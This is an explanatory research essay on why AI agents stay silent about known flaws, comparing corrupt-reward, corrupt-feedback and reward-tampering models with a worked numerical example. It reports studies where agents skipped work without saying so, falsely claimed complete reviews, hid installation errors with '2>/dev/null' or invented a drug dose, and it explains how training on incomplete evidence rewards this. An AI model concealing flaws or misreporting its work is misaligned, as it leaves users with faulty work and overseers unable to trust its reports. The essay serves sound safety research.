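# Silence about flaws in models of corrupted reward and decoupled feedback

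## What is being asked, and what does it mean for an agent to stay silent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score comes from an evaluator, who may be a person or another program. With current AI systems, the evaluator often has little information beyond the agent's own account of its work. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers who give an AI agent a long programming job rarely follow each step, so the agent's report often becomes the main record of what it changed and checked.

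Suppose an agent writes a program, notices a flaw in it, and submits it with a report that doesn't mention the flaw. The evaluator cannot see the flaw, so she takes the program to be sound and gives it a high score. She would have given a lower one if the agent had disclosed the flaw. Nobody tampered with the score, since the agent received exactly the one she meant to give. But it overstates the value of the work, and training on it will teach the agent to stay silent about flaws.

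AI safety researchers have a theory of rewards that go wrong. Much of it concerns *tampering*, where an agent interferes with the process that produces its score. Does the score in this story count as a corrupted reward under that theory? Do the designs built to stop tampering also remove the incentive to keep flaws hidden?

### States, actions, rewards and incentives

The standard model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent picks an *action*, and the state changes with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *reward function* R assigns a number to each state. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of an agent that pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid. Its reward at each step is the number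 of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

An agent's *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count less. With discounting, a run through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T has the return R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵀR(s_T). Training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return.

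In textbook reinforcement learning, the agent receives exactly the rewards the designers intended. In practice, the *observed reward*, which is the number the agent receives, can differ from the *true reward*, which is the value of an outcome by the designers' intended standard, regardless of what the evaluator knows. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) models this difference with the corrupt-reward MDP, in which a corruption function maps true reward to observed reward.

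For most jobs nobody can write the reward function down, so designers extract it from human judgement. In a simple form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person looks at two runs and picks the better one. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, set out the usual model of her choice, which is a noisy comparison of returns. If the runs return G and G′, she prefers the first with probability

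1 / (1 + exp(−β(G − G′))),

where a larger β means fewer slips. Equal returns make it a coin flip. Given enough comparisons, one can run the formula backwards: the choice frequencies reveal the difference in return between any two runs, and those differences are enough to determine the best policy. All of this assumes that she sees the runs in full. An evaluator who sees only part of each run compares what she *believes* the runs are worth, and the training process then optimises for her beliefs.

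"Incentive" also needs a definition, because the word suggests that the agent wants something. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define it by what a training method does to the policy, both where the policy ends up after long training and which way the average update pushes it along the way. So a method gives an incentive to stay silent if its updates make silence more likely on average, or if the policy it settles on is silent. The agent need not plan to deceive. For agents that do plan, Everitt and Hutter's group use the related idea of an *instrumental goal*, an event that the agent can bring about and that raises its observed reward.

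### Silence and three things that resemble it

*Silence* means not mentioning a flaw the agent knows of, while leaving all the evidence unchanged. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 account of working with Anthropic's models, describes a typical case. Its author gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, and the model often skipped substantial parts of it without saying so in its output. When he asked whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically replied immediately that it had not.

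That reply is the reason to call this silence rather than ignorance, but the author is unsure whether the knowledge was readily available to the model when it wrote its report. He also works on unusually hard tasks whose results are difficult to check, and he expects the problem to be worst there.

*Suppression* is an action that removes or blocks evidence the evaluator would otherwise have seen. In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The agent can add `2>/dev/null` to its command to discard any error messages, so if the installation fails, no error message appears in the log. An agent that only stayed silent would leave the error in the log without drawing attention to it, and a careful evaluator could still find it.

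A *false statement* is an explicit claim that the agent's own information contradicts. In *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) define an "honesty bug" as an explicit claim that conflicts with the system's own judgement at the time of reporting. In their example, an agent has just concluded that one test failed and then reports that all tests passed. Their definition excludes omissions. This keeps its boundary clear, but an agent could pass every such test without ever volunteering a flaw. The case studies in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) include a more blatant example of a false statement, in which an agent looked up the dose of a drug, its log recorded "Dose found: None", and it then reported a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

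The last of the four is *altering the recorded score*. Uesato and colleagues imagine an agent that can press a button to add points to its feedback. The evaluator's opinion of the work then matters little, because the agent receives a different number from the one she gave. With silence, suppression and false statements, the agent does receive her sincere judgement, and the problem is the information she based it on.

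Silence is also the hardest of the four to detect from the outside, because a silent report makes no claim about the flaw that an investigator could check. In the other cases, an investigator can check a false statement against the records, or compare the score the evaluator gave with the score the agent received.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents stay silent about incomplete work. The study gave twelve models file-review jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service, and used the record of each agent's actions to check whether it had looked at every file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, it had not. The agent admitted the gap in 19.6% of those incomplete runs, left it unmentioned in 27.5%, and falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8%. The mix varied widely by model. Grok-4.6 left the gap unmentioned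 in 66% of its incomplete reviews and made a false claim in 10%, whereas Claude Opus 5 never just left it unmentioned but made a false claim in 59%.

The 27.5% is probably the best available figure for silence, but it may include agents that were unaware of the gap they left out. Each agent had the list of opened files in its context and was instructed to describe the scope of its review, but some may have lost track of what they had opened. Smyth and colleagues deliberately make no inference about intent. The omissions mattered to the user because agents that left a gap unmentioned failed to report 42% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file.

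Yang and colleagues found that 37.24% of 435 work reports from real use contained at least one unfaithful claim. A report counts only if it asserts something false or unsupported, so we can learn little about silence from this figure.

Both Redwood Research and Smyth's group suspect that training causes the silence. The Redwood author guesses that training on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had done so. Smyth and colleagues suggest that a report which discloses partial coverage may be rated lower than one which claims completeness, in which case training would penalise disclosure. Neither tested the idea, but a simple numerical example shows how it would work.

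### A running example

Suppose an agent writes a program that has a flaw with probability 0.3. The agent always notices a flaw, but the evaluator never can. A flawless program is worth 1. If the agent discloses a flaw, someone repairs it, and the result is worth 0.6 after subtracting the effort of the repair. If the agent says nothing, the flawed program goes into use and is worth 0.2. These numbers are invented for illustration.

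The evaluator tries to score each program at what it is worth. When the agent discloses a flaw she believes it and gives 0.6. When the agent reports no flaw she has incomplete evidence, because a flawless program and a silently flawed one look the same to her. Let u be the probability she then gives to a hidden flaw. Her score is the average of the two possibilities, weighted by her belief:

(1 − u) × 1 + u × 0.2 = 1 − 0.8u.

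| Outcome | What it is worth | What the evaluator gives |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless, nothing to report | 1 | 1 − 0.8u |
| Flawed, disclosed and repaired | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Flawed, not mentioned | 0.2 | 1 − 0.8u |

An agent whose work has a flaw scores higher by staying silent than by disclosing it whenever 1 − 0.8u exceeds 0.6, or equivalently when u is below 0.5. With a fairly trusting evaluator (u = 0.1), the silent agent scores 0.92 for work worth 0.2, while the honest agent scores 0.6 for work worth 0.6.

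Training on these scores creates an incentive to stay silent, in both of Uesato and colleagues' senses of "incentive". While u stays at 0.1, silence scores 0.32 higher than disclosure, so the average update makes silence more likely, and a policy that keeps moving that way ends up never disclosing.

Comparisons between runs give the same result. With β = 10 in the formula for the evaluator's choices, she would prefer a silently flawed program to one whose flaw was disclosed and repaired about 2% of the time if she could see everything, but about 96% of the time at u = 0.1.

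To prevent this in the example, the evaluator's u would have to reach 0.5, which is more suspicion than the agent's habits could justify. If the agent hides every flaw, then 30% of the programs that arrive without a reported flaw have one, so the correct belief is u = 0.3. Silence then scores 0.76, still above 0.6. If the agent hides only some of its flaws, the correct u is lower and silence scores even higher.

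When u = 0.3, an evaluator who faces an always-silent agent and gives every program 0.76 is right on average, because the programs' average value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76. But she scores every flawless program too low and every flawed one far too high. An agent that always disclosed flaws would deliver an average value of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88, so silence reduces the value the designers get by an average of 0.12 per program.

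The quantity u closely resembles a probability in Lang and colleagues' software-installation example, where the evaluator sees a log with no message about one of the packages and assigns some probability to the agent having hidden a failed installation. If that probability is low enough, RLHF produces an agent that hides errors. Their agent suppresses evidence, while the agent here only fails to add any, but in both cases the evaluator's interpretation of the missing information determines the outcome.

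### Two designs built against tampering

*Decoupled approval*, from Uesato and colleagues, trains the agent on the evaluator's approval, which is her score for an action, including its long-run consequences. The action she scores is drawn independently of the action the agent takes, so an action that interferes with the feedback does not get credit for doing so.

In *current-reward-function optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007, the agent predicts possible futures and scores them all with the current reward function. Changing that function brings no gain in itself, because the agent does not use the changed version to judge its present choices.

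Both designs were meant to address tampering, but the silent agent in the example has not tampered with anything. The 0.92 is the evaluator's own opinion, recorded by an unaltered function. Uesato and colleagues assume that approval is accurate to begin with, and Everitt and Hutter's group say that their designs leave open how to specify a good reward function. The designs' guarantees therefore do not automatically extend to silence, and each design's effect on it has to be worked out separately.

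## Does a reward given on incomplete evidence count as corrupt?

A reward given on incomplete evidence counts as corrupt under the original 2017 definition. Models from 2020 and 2021 use narrower definitions, and on the most natural reading of them, an agent that stays silent about flaws has neither corrupted nor tampered with anything. All three came from overlapping groups of researchers, but they differ in how much of the path between the finished work and the recorded score the word "corrupt" covers.

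### The corrupt-reward MDP

In 2017, Everitt and colleagues defined the corrupt-reward MDP, or CRMDP, as a tuple

⟨S, A, 𝓡, T, Ṙ, C⟩.

S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, and 𝓡 a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Ṙ gives each state its true reward, where the dot marks a true quantity and a hat will mark an observed one. So far this is an ordinary MDP. The addition is the corruption function C, which takes a state and a true reward and returns the reward the agent observes there:

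R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)).

In an uncorrupted state, C_s returns the true reward unchanged. One example of corruption is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so in that state C_s turns every true reward into 1. Another is a boat-racing game in which a real agent learned to circle a small lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly while losing every race. The reward in the lagoon is corrupt only because the designers wanted the boat to race. Nothing in the game malfunctioned, and the agent didn't interfere with the score.

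According to a footnote to the definition, a CRMDP could equally well be defined without C, by a pair of reward functions, Ṙ and R̂, with the corruption as the difference between them. This version doesn't require a correct signal that is damaged on its way to the agent. No such signal exists in the case of the silent agent, because the evaluator never has the figure 0.2 in mind. A CRMDP needs only the number the designers would want the agent to receive and the number it does receive.

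*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) still uses the definition. It places language models in a CRMDP, where they must determine from a verified record whether the reward channel is corrupt.

### A corruption function made of beliefs

Everitt and colleagues list a deceived supervisor as a source of error, along with bugs in evaluation programs and hijacked reward channels. They don't define a corruption function for her, but one can build it from the evaluator in Lang and colleagues' model, who scores a run at its expected return given what she has seen. In the running example, a run is a single program, so run and state are the same.

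Let O(s) be what the evaluator has seen when the world is in state s, and let B(s′ | O(s)) be the probability she then gives to each state s′ it might be in. Her score is the expected true reward under that belief:

R̂(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) Ṙ(s′), summed over all s′.

C_s is then the function that turns Ṙ(s) into this number. In the running example, the states are the three possible outcomes, and the sum for a program with no reported flaw is 1 − 0.8u, as before.

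| State | True reward | Observed at u = 0.1 | Error | Observed at u = 0.3 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless | 1 | 0.92 | −0.08 | 0.76 | −0.24 |
| Flawed and disclosed | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Flawed and unmentioned | 0.2 | 0.92 | +0.72 | 0.76 | +0.56 |

Two of the three states are corrupt. One of them is the flawless program, which loses 0.08 to the evaluator's mild suspicion.

No value of u would fix this. The evaluator must give the same score to two states that look the same to her, and if their true rewards differ, that score can be right for at most one of them. At u = 0 she is right about the flawless program and overrates the silently flawed one by 0.8, while at u = 1 she is right about the flawed program and underrates the flawless one by 0.8. So whenever states with different true rewards look alike to her, at least one of them is corrupt, however carefully she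 reasons.

The construction works only if the state contains everything that affects the score. When the agent submits a flawed program, the evaluator scores it 0.6 or 0.92 depending on the report. If the state described only the program, the same state could get either score, and R̂ would not be a function of the state. The state therefore has to include what the evaluator has been told. Everitt and colleagues let rewards depend on the state alone and point out that this is a minor restriction, since one can always enlarge the state to include whatever else matters.

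To cover an agent's reports, Lang and colleagues' model also has to treat them as part of the environment, though for a different reason. It assumes that the evaluator's observations depend on the environment and not directly on the agent's actions, which excludes systems that tell people how things went. Their example is an AI that manages someone's assets and falsely assures her that they are growing. If the report is a file in the environment, however, it is evidence like any other, and their formula applies to it.

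The model also has to account for the evaluator's beliefs. The 2017 results assume that C never changes, so the same state always produces the same observed reward. But an evaluator who reads a hundred reports and later discovers a few hidden flaws will become more suspicious. If her u rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the reward for the same silent report falls from 0.92 to 0.76. One can hold u fixed, which is reasonable over a short period of training, or make it part of the state as well. If u is part of the state, the agent's own conduct changes the later reward for silence. Everitt and colleagues list corruption functions that the agent can influence among their open questions.

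"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" represents an agent's uncertainty with classes of CRMDPs in which any candidate true reward function can be paired with any candidate corruption function. This fits poorly when rewards depend on an evaluator's beliefs, because changing the true reward function can then change the corruption function too. Suppose a program with a hidden flaw were worth 0.5 instead of 0.2. At u = 0.1, the evaluator would then give every program without a reported flaw 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The flawless program's observed reward would rise from 0.92 to 0.95, although neither its state nor its own true reward had changed. One can still write down the right C for any one true reward function, but the two can't be varied independently.

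This fits with a caveat in the 2017 paper, where Everitt and colleagues write that misevaluation is probably better analysed under different assumptions. They say that the source of the corruption is unimportant in standard CRMDPs. But they also prove that no agent can do well without some assumption about C, and the assumption behind their most hopeful results suits faulty sensors. A faulty sensor's error depends on where the agent is when it receives the reward, not on which state the reward is about. A misinformed evaluator's error depends on the work she is judging, wherever the agent is. The caveat doesn't change the definition, so the silent agent's 0.92 is still a corrupt reward, but remedies for faulty sensors may not work on it.

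### Is a calibrated evaluator only noisy?

"Corrupt" may seem too strong a word for rewards from an evaluator who is right on average. Most reinforcement learning methods cope with noisy rewards, because random errors average out over many trials. Everitt and colleagues distinguish corruption from noise and call corruption the harder problem, because the observed reward may not be an unbiased estimate of the true one.

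The evaluator with u = 0.3 who faces an always-silent agent is such a case. Her average error is

0.7 × (−0.24) + 0.3 × 0.56 = 0,

which looks just like noise with a mean of zero.

Unlike noise, however, this error doesn't average out within each state. If the agent submits the same flawed program a thousand times without disclosing the flaw, an evaluator with that belief gives it 0.76 every time. The errors cancel only if one pools flawless programs with flawed ones, but the agent never chooses between those, and it knows which kind it has. When its program is flawed, it can disclose the flaw, and the evaluator makes no error, or it can stay silent, and she errs by 0.56 in its favour. Training compares these two actions, so the error biases the comparison towards silence.

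By contrast, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) analyzes real noise, where the scores from a verifier, the program that checks a model's answers, sometimes flip at random. With probability p, every score q in a group of answers becomes 1 − q. In the simplest case, where the checks alone determine every score, the expected advantage of one answer over the others is multiplied by 1 − 2p. If p is below one half, the advantage keeps its sign, so training still pushes in the right direction on average.

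In the running example, if the verifier flips a tenth of its scores (p = 0.1), that rule turns the true rewards into averages of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26 for the silently flawed program and 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 for the disclosed one. Disclosure is still ahead by 0.32, so the verifier still teaches disclosure. An evaluator who puts a tenth of her belief on a hidden flaw (u = 0.1) teaches silence, which is ahead by the same 0.32. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* notes that the reassuring result holds for this particular flipping rule, not for erroneous verifiers in general.

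A more careful objector could ask for an evaluator who is calibrated to whatever policy the agent follows. Lang and colleagues briefly discuss this case. If the evaluator knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly, a policy's average observed return would equal its average true return. She could give correct feedback without looking at the work, by calculating how well the policy does. Honesty would then win in the running example, by an average of 0.88 to 0.76.

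They call this case unrealistic. It would also require an unusual kind of training, in which someone compares whole policies with each other and the evaluator adjusts her beliefs to each policy before scoring anything. In ordinary training, she scores individual pieces of work with the beliefs she has at the time.

If the evaluator is correctly calibrated to an agent that always discloses its flaws, her u is 0. She correctly scores a flawless program 1 and a program with a disclosed flaw 0.6, so none of the states the agent visits is corrupt. But if the agent once stayed silent about a flaw, it would score 1 for work worth 0.2. The gain from silence is 0.4 − 0.8u, which is largest when u = 0, so the evaluator's justified trust in an honest agent also gives that agent the largest incentive to hide a flaw.

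### Is everything corrupt, or nothing?

Another objection is that the label covers too much. At u = 0.1, even an agent that discloses every flaw receives a corrupt reward for all its flawless programs, which make up 70% of the total, because the evaluator is slightly wary. Few teachers, reviewers or customers know everything relevant about the work they judge. A category that includes both a wary reviewer and a short-circuiting shower may not seem very useful.

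The breadth was deliberate, since Everitt and colleagues set out to bring very different errors into one framework. The complaint is still partly right. That a reward is corrupt somewhere tells us that maximising the observed reward may not maximise the true one. It doesn't tell us that the agent has an incentive to hide flaws. At u = 0.6, for instance, a program with no reported flaw scores 0.52. That is wrong for the flawless program and wrong for the silently flawed one, so both states remain corrupt, but disclosure now pays 0.6 and the incentive to hide has gone. (There is a new problem, in that an agent with a flawless program could gain 0.08 by inventing a flaw.)

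*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) uses a narrower label, reward hacking. It distinguishes a true reward, which correctly implements what the designers intended, from a misspecified one, and counts an output as reward hacking only if its misspecified reward is higher than its true reward. In the running example, the silently flawed program qualifies because its misspecified reward is 0.92 and its true reward is 0.2. The flawless program, with 0.92 and 1, does not qualify, and neither does the disclosed one. For spotting the behaviour that matters here, this one-sided test is better than asking whether a state is corrupt. It uses the same pair of reward functions as the footnote in the 2017 paper, so it refines the older definition.

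At the other extreme, one could say that nothing here is corrupt because the true reward is the evaluator's verdict. The program is for her, so if she rates it at 0.92, it is worth 0.92. Ṙ and R̂ are then the same function, and C never changes the reward. The formalism allows this, and it is the right choice for some tasks. For example, a joke meant to make the evaluator laugh succeeds if she laughs.

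It is the wrong choice for a program, because the evaluator's verdict rests on a belief about the program that she would drop if she learned of the flaw. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked to them as if the hand was holding it. Lang and Forré propose to treat such feedback as being about the behaviour the evaluator believes she saw. The feedback is then evidence that she likes grasping, which is true. If it were treated as a verdict on what really happened, it would suggest that she likes hands that hover in front of balls.

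Their model represents a piece of behaviour as a list of features, and the evaluator has a fixed weight for each feature that measures how much she likes it. The true return is the sum of these weights, each scaled by how strongly the feature is really present. Her feedback is the same sum, but with each weight scaled by how strongly she believes the feature is present.

In the running example, the features could be "flawless", "flaw repaired" and "flaw still there", with weights 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The silently flawed program has the features (0, 0, 1), which gives 0.2. At u = 0.1 the evaluator believes it has (0.9, 0, 0.1), which gives 0.92. The weights, which represent what she wants, are the same in both calculations, so the gap comes entirely from what she believes about the program. To defend the view that 0.92 is the true reward, one would have to add a feature such as "I haven't heard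 about any flaw" and claim that she values it for its own sake, which few people who order software do.

Lang and Forré's model also covers an evaluator who has all the evidence but can't interpret it. In their example, she can read all of a proof attempt but can't tell whether it is correct. Correct and incorrect proofs look alike to her, so the argument about states that look the same still applies.

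### Feedback given and feedback received

In 2020 several of the same researchers divided the path from the work to the score into two stages. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, introduced the corrupt-feedback MDP, or CFMDP, together with a simulated 3D world for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. A CFMDP is a tuple

(S, A, D, K, p, f, r, γ, c).

S, A and γ are the states, actions and discount factor. p is the distribution of starting states, f gives the probabilities of moving between states, and r is the true reward function, which now depends on both state and action. The new parts are a set K of queries the agent can put to whoever provides the feedback, a set D of possible answers, and the corruption function c.

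At each step t the agent takes an action and submits a query K_t. The feedback provider replies with

D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t),

which Kumar and colleagues call the true feedback. What reaches the agent is

D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}).

The agent's designers choose the feedback function δ, so it is not part of the tuple. They may ask for rewards, demonstrations of what to do, or approval of an action. The corruption function comes with the environment, and nobody chooses it.

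Corruption in a CFMDP is therefore a difference between the feedback someone gives and the feedback the agent receives. When the silent agent submits its flawed program, the evaluator gives 0.92 and the agent receives 0.92, so c has changed nothing. The error of 0.72 is already in the feedback the evaluator gives, which is part of δ.

Another agent might disclose its flaw, earn 0.6, and then press a button that adds 0.4 to the record. In that case δ returns 0.6, and c changes it to 1. In a CRMDP, both this agent and the silent one receive a corrupt reward, and the gap between observed and true reward is larger for the silent agent. In a CFMDP, only the agent that pressed the button has received corrupted feedback.

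Uesato and colleagues, who work with CFMDPs, measure corruption this way. In their experiments, a feedback value was stored in the positions of physical blocks, which the agent could push. They counted an episode as tampering if the value the agent read and the value the feedback function had written differed by more than a fixed threshold. If an agent only kept quiet about its flaws, the two values would be the same.

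This doesn't mean that Kumar and colleagues, who invented the CFMDP, thought misinformed feedback harmless. They point out that standard reinforcement learning assumes feedback is both secure, meaning that the agent receives what the provider sent, and accurate, meaning that what the provider sent reflects what the designers want. To study tampering by itself, they drop the security assumption and keep the accuracy assumption. They also note that the 2017 paper used "corruption" for failures of both kinds. Silence leaves the feedback secure but makes it inaccurate, so their accuracy assumption excludes it.

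Two of their own examples complicate this reading, because they treat a misinformed judgement as part of the corruption function. One is a personal assistant, for which they define c as the difference between the user's reported and idealised preferences, and say that it depends partly on "biases in information available" to her. Elsewhere they consider a supervisor who gets her news from inaccurate sources. They say that her approval may be highly corrupted, since she would disapprove if she knew better, while a reward based on her bank balance would hardly be affected.

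One can reproduce that result by letting δ stand for the approval the evaluator would give if she knew everything. For the silently flawed program, δ is then 0.2 and c adds 0.72. The formal definition also allows δ to be the judgement the evaluator actually makes, because the modeller decides what δ stands for. This second reading seems more natural, since δ is described as the provider's reply to the agent, and nobody ever gives the fully informed reply of 0.2. The choice matters because the guarantees for decoupled approval require δ to be accurate.

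Kumar and colleagues also note that a CFMDP applies corruption only to the output of the feedback function and assumes that its inputs, the current state and action, arrive intact. In their simulated world, the feedback provider's view can be misleading, depending on where the agent looks, and they suggest that the CFMDP could be extended to represent this. A report that omits a flaw misleads the evaluator in much the same way.

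### Tampering with the function, tampering with its input, and gaming

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues asked how the agent got its unintended reward. They use "reward tampering" to mean improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and they say this is narrower than reward corruption. They describe two kinds of reward tampering and illustrate both with the grid of rocks and diamonds.

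*Reward-function tampering* concerns the implemented reward function, such as a program that computes the score. Designers rely, often implicitly, on conditions under which this function matches the intended one or will come to match it. Typically, the agent must not alter the source code or the feedback that trains the function. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences the function by making one of these conditions fail. In one example grid, the agent can step on special tiles that change the rewards for rocks and diamonds. The initial function wrongly rewards rocks, and a user on the route will correct it if the agent passes her. The designers' conditions are that the agent doesn't step on the special tiles and doesn't bypass the user.

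A reward function rarely has direct access to the facts, so designers assume some relationship between its input and the features of the world that matter to the task. Some variation in that relationship is acceptable, as when a robot turns its head and its camera shows something else. *Input tampering* occurs when the agent changes the relationship "beyond its intended range of variation". In the grid, the agent can do this by adding fake diamonds to its own observations, which Everitt and colleagues liken to taping little pictures to a camera lens.

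They treat input tampering as a special case of *gaming*, in which an agent collects unintended reward from a badly specified reward function. In mere gaming, the agent goes to a state where the function gives too much reward, as the boat does in its lagoon, without altering the function or the relationship between facts and input.

The simplest way to classify silence is as mere gaming. The report is part of the state, and the evaluator reads it correctly. Her rule is to give 0.92 when the report mentions no flaw, which is too high in one of the states where the rule applies. The agent goes to that state without changing her rule or her view of the report.

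One argument that silence is input tampering rests on how Everitt and colleagues define the relationship between facts and input, which is roughly how the input responds when a fact that matters to the task changes. Putting a flaw into an agent's program changes the report if the agent discloses its flaws, but changes nothing the evaluator sees if the agent stays silent. So if the designers meant the report to respond to flaws, silence takes the relationship outside its intended range. We know what was intended in the file-review study by Smyth and colleagues, where the agents were instructed to describe the scope of their review, so an agent that left out a gap broke a stated expectation. The case is much weaker for a chat assistant that nobody asked to volunteer its mistakes.

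Silence can resemble reward-function tampering. The agent that walks around the user touches no code and sends no false data. It only avoids a meeting that would have led to a correction, but Everitt and colleagues count that as tampering because the designers were relying on the meeting. Now suppose the evaluator's scores are used to train a reward model, a program that learns to imitate her judgement. If an agent stays silent about its flaws during this training, the reward model learns that reports that mention no flaws deserve 0.92, and it misses the correction that disclosure would have brought. If the designers were relying on the evaluator to hear about known flaws, silence has broken one of their assumptions.

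Suppression and false statements are easier to classify. An agent that discards error messages prevents the log from showing that an installation failed. An agent that reports "all tests passed" after one of them failed is acting much like one that tapes a fake diamond to the lens. Both are input tampering if the designers relied on the log or the report to track the facts.

The fact that an agent removed evidence doesn't by itself show that it went beyond what the designers intended. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) studies assistants that interfere with what the human they are helping can see. Interference destroys useful information, but it can also communicate something that only the assistant knows, which sometimes improves the outcome.

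No such condition applies to altering the recorded score. Everitt and colleagues discuss tampering with a reward program's output and with its source code under the same heading, reward-function tampering.

The table compares the four behaviours under the three models. Its entries hold if the true reward is the designers' standard, not the evaluator's verdict, and if the evaluator doesn't fully detect what the agent has done. An asterisk marks an entry that depends on a modelling choice.

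| Behaviour | CRMDP (2017) | CFMDP (2020) | Tampering or gaming (2021) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Corrupt | Not corrupted if δ is her actual judgement; corrupted if δ is her fully informed judgement* | Mere gaming; input or reward-function tampering if the designers relied on disclosure* |
| Suppression | Corrupt | As for silence* | Input tampering if the designers relied on the missing evidence; otherwise mere gaming* |
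| False statement | Corrupt | As for silence* | Input tampering if the designers relied on the report; otherwise mere gaming* |
| Altering the recorded score | Corrupt | Corrupted | Reward-function tampering |

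## What does training on incomplete evidence teach an agent to do?

Whatever we call the silent agent's reward, training on it teaches the agent to do what looks best to the evaluator. Lang and colleagues proved that if this differs from what is best, the agent will get her to overrate its work, sacrifice some actual performance to stop her underrating it, or both. Later experiments with language models have found a good deal of overrating, though few studies report how much of it comes from silence.

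### From beliefs to an objective

Lang and colleagues' evaluator compares whole runs, where a run is a sequence of states. She doesn't see the states themselves, only the observations they produce. Her beliefs form a matrix B, with a row for everything she might see and a column for every run that might have happened. Each entry is the probability she gives to that run after seeing what the row describes. In the running example the matrix is small:

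| What she sees | Flawless | Flawed, disclosed | Flawed, unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flaw reported | 1 − u | 0 | u |
| Flaw reported | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying B by the true returns (1, 0.6 and 0.2) reproduces the evaluator's two scores, 1 − 0.8u and 0.6. In general, if G is the true return and O(s) is what she sees of run s, the return she perceives is

G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s)).

This is the observed reward from the belief-based corruption function, extended from single states to whole runs.

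When the evaluator compares two runs, these perceived returns go into the noisy choice formula. Ordinary RLHF treats her choices as evidence about G, as if she had seen everything. With enough comparisons, it recovers G_obs up to a constant. It then looks for the policy with the highest J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the runs that π produces. The designers wanted the highest J(π), the same average taken with G. Lang and colleagues call this standard procedure naive and point out that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that skips the separate reward model, has the same problem.

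The evaluator's beliefs don't have to be sensible for any of this to hold. B can contain any probabilities as long as each row sums to 1 and B stays fixed while the policy changes. The second condition rules out an evaluator who knows exactly how the agent behaves.

### Two ways to go wrong

For a single run, the *overestimation error* E⁺ is G_obs − G if that is positive, and zero otherwise. The *underestimation error* E⁻ is G − G_obs if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Averaging over the runs a policy produces gives the policy's two average errors. Lang and colleagues then define two kinds of misbehaviour, both relative to some reference policy, which is normally the truly best one:

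- A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error is higher and its J_obs is higher.
- A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error is lower and its J is lower.

Overjustification can be wasteful even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. The paper's example is a PhD student who meets with an advisor for one hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. If the student spends the whole hour on last week's work, the advisor learns more about it, but they have no time left to plan.

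With u = 0.1, the running example gives:

| | Always discloses flaws | Never discloses flaws |
|---|---|---|
| J (true average) | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| J_obs (perceived average) | 0.824 | 0.92 |
| Average overestimation error | 0 | 0.216 |
| Average underestimation error | 0.056 | 0.056 |

So silence is deceptive inflation. It isn't overjustification, because the evaluator underrates flawless programs by the same amount under both policies.

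Silence counts as deceptive under this definition if the person judging the work overrates it more than she would under the reference policy, and the agent looks better as a result. The definition doesn't require intent, and it covers leaving a false belief in place as well as planting one. One might object to the word "deceptive" for an agent that only leaves a false belief in place.

### Why at least one of them must happen

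Lang and colleagues' Theorem 4.5 assumes deterministic observations, meaning that the same state always looks the same to the evaluator. Under that assumption, if a policy π* is truly optimal but doesn't maximise J_obs, and a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but isn't truly optimal, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to π*.

The proof is mostly bookkeeping. For every run, G_obs − G = E⁺ − E⁻, because at most one of the two errors is above zero. Averaging over a policy's runs gives

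J_obs(π) − J(π) = (average E⁺) − (average E⁻).

For the silent policy in the table, J_obs − J is 0.92 − 0.76, which equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error, 0.216 − 0.056. Moving from π* to π_obs raises J_obs and lowers J, so this difference grows. The average overestimation error must therefore rise or the average underestimation error must fall. Deceptive inflation is a rise in overestimation error together with the higher J_obs, and overjustification is a fall in underestimation error together with the lower J.

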